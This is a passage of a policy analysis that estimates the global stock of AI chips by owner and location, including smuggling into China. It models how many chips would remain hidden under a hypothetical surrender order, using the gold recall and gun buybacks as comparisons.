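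Epoch AI knows more about CoreWeave, the largest of the newer companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave told investors that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, but for 2025 it disclosed only its electrical capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch divided the added capacity by the power that each chip model needs and estimated that CoreWeave had installed about 247,000 more chips. Including chips bought but not yet installed, the total came to about 852,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch calculated that the chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

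| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud firms | 14.2 million | 71% | Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% | Electrical capacity and size of data centres |
| Chinese companies, lawfully obtained | 1.16 million | 6% | Sales of China-market chips, Huawei's output |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 million | 3% | Court cases and news reports |
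| Everyone else | 2.6 million | 13% | What is left of the total |

The figure for Chinese companies comes from the New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. It is close to the 1.2 million legally imported and Chinese-made chips that Epoch's figures imply.

The last row includes smaller cloud companies, universities, government agencies and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Epoch has no full breakdown but thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the chips in this row. There is no separate estimate for governments and no good figure for universities. Nvidia attributes 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning national projects outside the United States, but companies usually own the chips in those projects.

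Individuals barely appear in these figures because Epoch leaves out the graphics chips in gaming computers. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Assuming each had 1 per cent of an H100's speed, one year's output would add a million H100-equivalents, spread over tens of millions of owners. An order that covered these chips would reach as many households as the gold recall. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt nearly all of these owners, since an owner would need 1,600 such chips to meet it.

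The companies that develop the most advanced models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists cloud suppliers as the owners of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of what was running. Officials would need the cloud company's cooperation, not the developer's, to collect the chips a developer rents for training.

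Customs records show where the chips are, which affects whose law applies. Epoch finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. On that basis, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Buying them at $20,000 each would have cost nearly $290 billion, compared with $100 billion for five million.

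Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their locations. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, account for about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Officials could serve notice on a handful of companies in a day, but they would have to visit far more than 60 sites to collect most of the chips.

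### How many chips have smugglers already hidden?

The United States has barred exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. This smuggling is the most direct evidence of how many chips people can hide from a government.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this total for false allegations and for shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got 530,000. The second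 multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell, and came to 700,000.

The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both draw on some of the same news reports and both depend on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch allows that investigators might have noticed anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the smuggling. If none of the allegations were false, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 3 million at 10 per cent and 375,000 at 80 per cent.

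After a surrender order, officials might look for missing chips by comparing the number a company imported with the number found at its sites. In one of the largest cases, according to press reports cited by Epoch, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison did not show where the other 50,000 or so had gone.

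Other estimates vary widely. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this by the power rating of each chip alone to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Since a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, 1.5 million of them could equal 3.75 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.5 gigawatts also included the rest of each server, the total would be only about 1 million H100-equivalents, based on CoreWeave's average of 1,472 watts per H100.

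Trade figures support the view that large numbers of chips are being diverted to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia disputes that diversion is so large. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson said that recent court cases involved diversion of less than half of 1 per cent, but those cases include only the diversion that investigators have caught.

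If Epoch's middle estimate is right, about 3 per cent of chips were already out of officials' sight before any government tried to collect them. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave only 1.5 per cent, or 300,000 chips, untraced. Both estimates could be right if China joined the search, as the project's scenario assumes, because Chinese officials might be able to find chips that are hidden from American ones.

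### Chips compared with gold and guns

| Feature | Gold coins | Guns | AI chips | Which way it pushes chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of sale | Almost none, apart from the banks' 1933 lists | Good in Victoria, poor in New Zealand | Good for first buyers, poor after resale | Surrender |
| Number of owners | Perhaps millions | Hundreds of thousands in Australia | Five firms own 71% | Surrender |
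| Size | Fits in a pocket | Fits in a cupboard | A few chips fit in a car, a large cluster fills a building | Concealment for small lots |
| Power and cooling | None | None | About 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 in use | Surrender, unless the chips are idle |
| Income from use | None | Little | About $20,000 a year for each H100, before costs | Either way |
| Value with age | Rose by 69% in 1934 | Falls slowly | Useful life of 3 to 6 years | Surrender, if new chips stay on sale |
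| Replacement | Illegal | Legal types easy to buy | Easy unless governments control new sales | Either way |

Sales records are better for chips than they were for gold or most guns, but they show who bought a chip, not who has it now. Smugglers have also learned to pass inspections. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates used substitute servers and moved identification labels so that auditors would not notice hardware was missing. A surrender order would give dishonest owners the same incentive to swap hardware and labels, so officials would have to test the chips they received, not just read their labels.

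Electricity use is the biggest practical difference between AI chips and gold or guns. A thousand H100s and their servers draw about 1.5 megawatts, more than a thousand average American homes, and cooling and other equipment add to that. Officials could use Epoch's method for CoreWeave to check an owner's declaration. If a company declared 400 H100s at a site whose servers drew 1.5 megawatts, it would have to explain what the rest of the power was for. This check would not work for chips in storage, which use no power. But stored chips also earn nothing, so an owner would have to expect a large later reward to make storing them worthwhile.

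Outsiders can also detect chips that are connected to a network. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because their monitoring software was visible from outside the network. Lava could not tell where in the network the chips were, and a careful owner could have hidden them by changing a setting.

The effect of income on compliance depends on the owner. A cloud company has more to lose from surrender than someone who keeps a gun at home, so it has more reason to resist. But it needs customers to earn that income, and it would struggle to advertise chips it was hiding. A firm that used its chips for its own research would need no customers, so it would lose less by hiding them.

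Chips normally lose value as faster ones appear, which should encourage owners to surrender them, but some older chips have recently risen in price. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, argued in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. If a surrender order also stopped the sale of new chips, old ones would become scarcer still. People who hid them could then gain by waiting, as people who kept their gold gained from Roosevelt's revaluation.

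Hidden chips would wear out, unlike the $20 gold coins that Americans kept in 1933, which were as good as new decades later. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, as in the Meta figure, a hidden stock of one million would fall to about 620,000 in five years, assuming nobody could repair or replace them.

Letting owners buy replacements, as Australia did after its gun buyback, would make surrender easier to accept but would largely defeat the order's purpose. Banning replacements would give owners more reason to hide their chips.

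### An illustration by group of owner

The scenario below applies the surrender rates for gold and guns to the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that every country issues the order at once, that owners are paid, and that no new chips replace the old ones.

For companies that officials can name, the low and high surrender rates are 67 and 95 per cent. Both come from New Zealand's recorded military-style guns, and the higher one includes owners whose applications police were still processing. For smaller owners, the rates are those of the gold recall, 37 per cent counted from the April order and 66 per cent counted from the March peak. For smuggled chips, the low rate is 4 per cent, the share of missing gold coin that people eventually returned, and the high rate is 21 per cent, the share of gold coin that came in after March 1933.

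| Owner | Stock (millions) | Low and high rates | Left at the low rate (millions) | Left at the high rate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud firms | 14.20 | 67%, 95% | 4.69 | 0.71 |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.40 | 67%, 95% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 | 67%, 95% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 2.58 | 37%, 66% | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 | 4%, 21% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
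| Total | 20.00 | 61%, 89% | 7.79 | 2.24 |

Developers seldom publish how many chips they use for a training run, so the best available guide is the size of the largest single data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI had about 510,000 by March 2026. Even at the high rates, the chips left over would be enough for about seven data centres of the June 2025 size, or four the size of Abilene. At the low rates, they would be enough for 15 the size of Abilene.

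The result depends most on what share of their chips the five cloud companies surrender. Raising that share from 67 to 95 per cent, with nothing else changed, cuts the unsurrendered stock by 4 million H100-equivalents, or 72 per cent of the difference between the two totals. The lower share roughly matches one or two of the five refusing to surrender any chips, since Epoch estimates that each of the top four owns four to seven times as much Nvidia computing power as xAI.

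The smuggling estimate has a wide range but matters much less. If smugglers had moved 1.6 million chips instead of 660,000, the extra chips would be subtracted from the "everyone else" row, and the residual stock would rise by only 300,000 to 400,000.

The date of the order would matter as much as how well owners complied. With a stock of 52 million chips at the end of 2026 and the same rates, between 5.8 million and 20 million would remain. A government that achieved the high rates would leave more than twice as many chips if it waited a year to issue the order.

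### Would the largest owners comply or sue?

The low rate for the five cloud companies is probably too pessimistic. Their data centres are in known places, auditors check their accounts, and many of their employees would know about a hidden cluster. RW Arms, which was in a similar position on a smaller scale, gave up all its bump stocks without payment. If the five companies handed in 99 per cent of their chips, between 1.7 million and 3.2 million chips would remain, and at least 70 per cent of those would belong to smaller owners and smugglers.

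But large companies can also afford to fight an order in court. If a judge suspended the order for these five, 14.2 million H100-equivalents would stay where they were. The delay could be short or very long. The Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case in less than two months, while the challenge to Canada's gun ban was still going after six years.

A company that sues does not hide its chips, so officials could collect them later if the government won. The greater risk is that the stock would keep growing during the lawsuit. At the 2026 pace, two months would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents to the stock of 20 million, more than the whole residual stock at the high rates. The government could avoid most of that growth by stopping new sales until the case ended. If Congress also let the government take chips through the quick procedure it uses for land, only a challenge to the order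 itself could delay collection.

### What if a country refuses?

If China refused, all 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country would stay there, including the smuggled ones. The total left unsurrendered would be 3.5 million at the high compliance rates and 8.6 million at the low ones. At the high rates, that is 1.2 million more than if China joined the order, which exceeds the 880,000 that smaller owners everywhere would keep. At the low rates, China's refusal would add only 800,000, half of what smaller owners would keep. A refusing country therefore adds more to the total than smaller owners do only if most other owners comply.

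The other countries could limit China's access to chips abroad. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies lawfully rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American controls restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it. ChinaTalk estimates that, including these chips, China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If Epoch's estimate of the number inside China is right, Chinese companies rent roughly a million abroad, and they would lose access to those if the host countries took part in the order.

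China could also keep making chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts Huawei's output, measured in computing power, at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. The share is small because Nvidia is growing so fast. If Nvidia stopped selling, Huawei could become the world's largest supplier of new chips without increasing its output. Even full compliance in other countries would not solve that problem, which is why the main plans begin with an agreement between the United States and China.

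A refusal by the United States would matter most. About 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are probably there, so an order that every other country fully obeyed would reach less than 30 per cent of the world's stock.

### Do scattered chips matter?

In the scenario, smaller owners would keep between 880,000 and 1.6 million chips, spread across many sites. A large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly over fast connections, so fifty chips in a university laboratory and eight in a hospital cannot easily work together on one. Counting such chips as a fraction of the Abilene site's total therefore exaggerates the danger.

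Scattered chips are sometimes brought together, as the Chinese black market shows. Most sellers there deal in small quantities, but Epoch describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch counts the order as 2,400 H100-equivalents, which by Scher and colleagues' figures could reach the limit in their draft treaty in about five days.

Someone trying to assemble a much larger cluster would have more trouble staying hidden. To match Abilene, a buyer would have to find more than half a million H100-equivalents on the black market and a site with hundreds of megawatts of power. Epoch estimates that 590 megawatts are available to Abilene's computing equipment alone. An order meant to stop the largest training runs could therefore work even if a fairly large number of chips were never surrendered, as long as officials watched for big users of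 electricity.

At the high rates, smaller owners would keep 880,000 chips, too many for an order meant to enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's. Those chips would be enough for more than 360 clusters of the size that the appliance maker ordered, each drawing about 3.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do.
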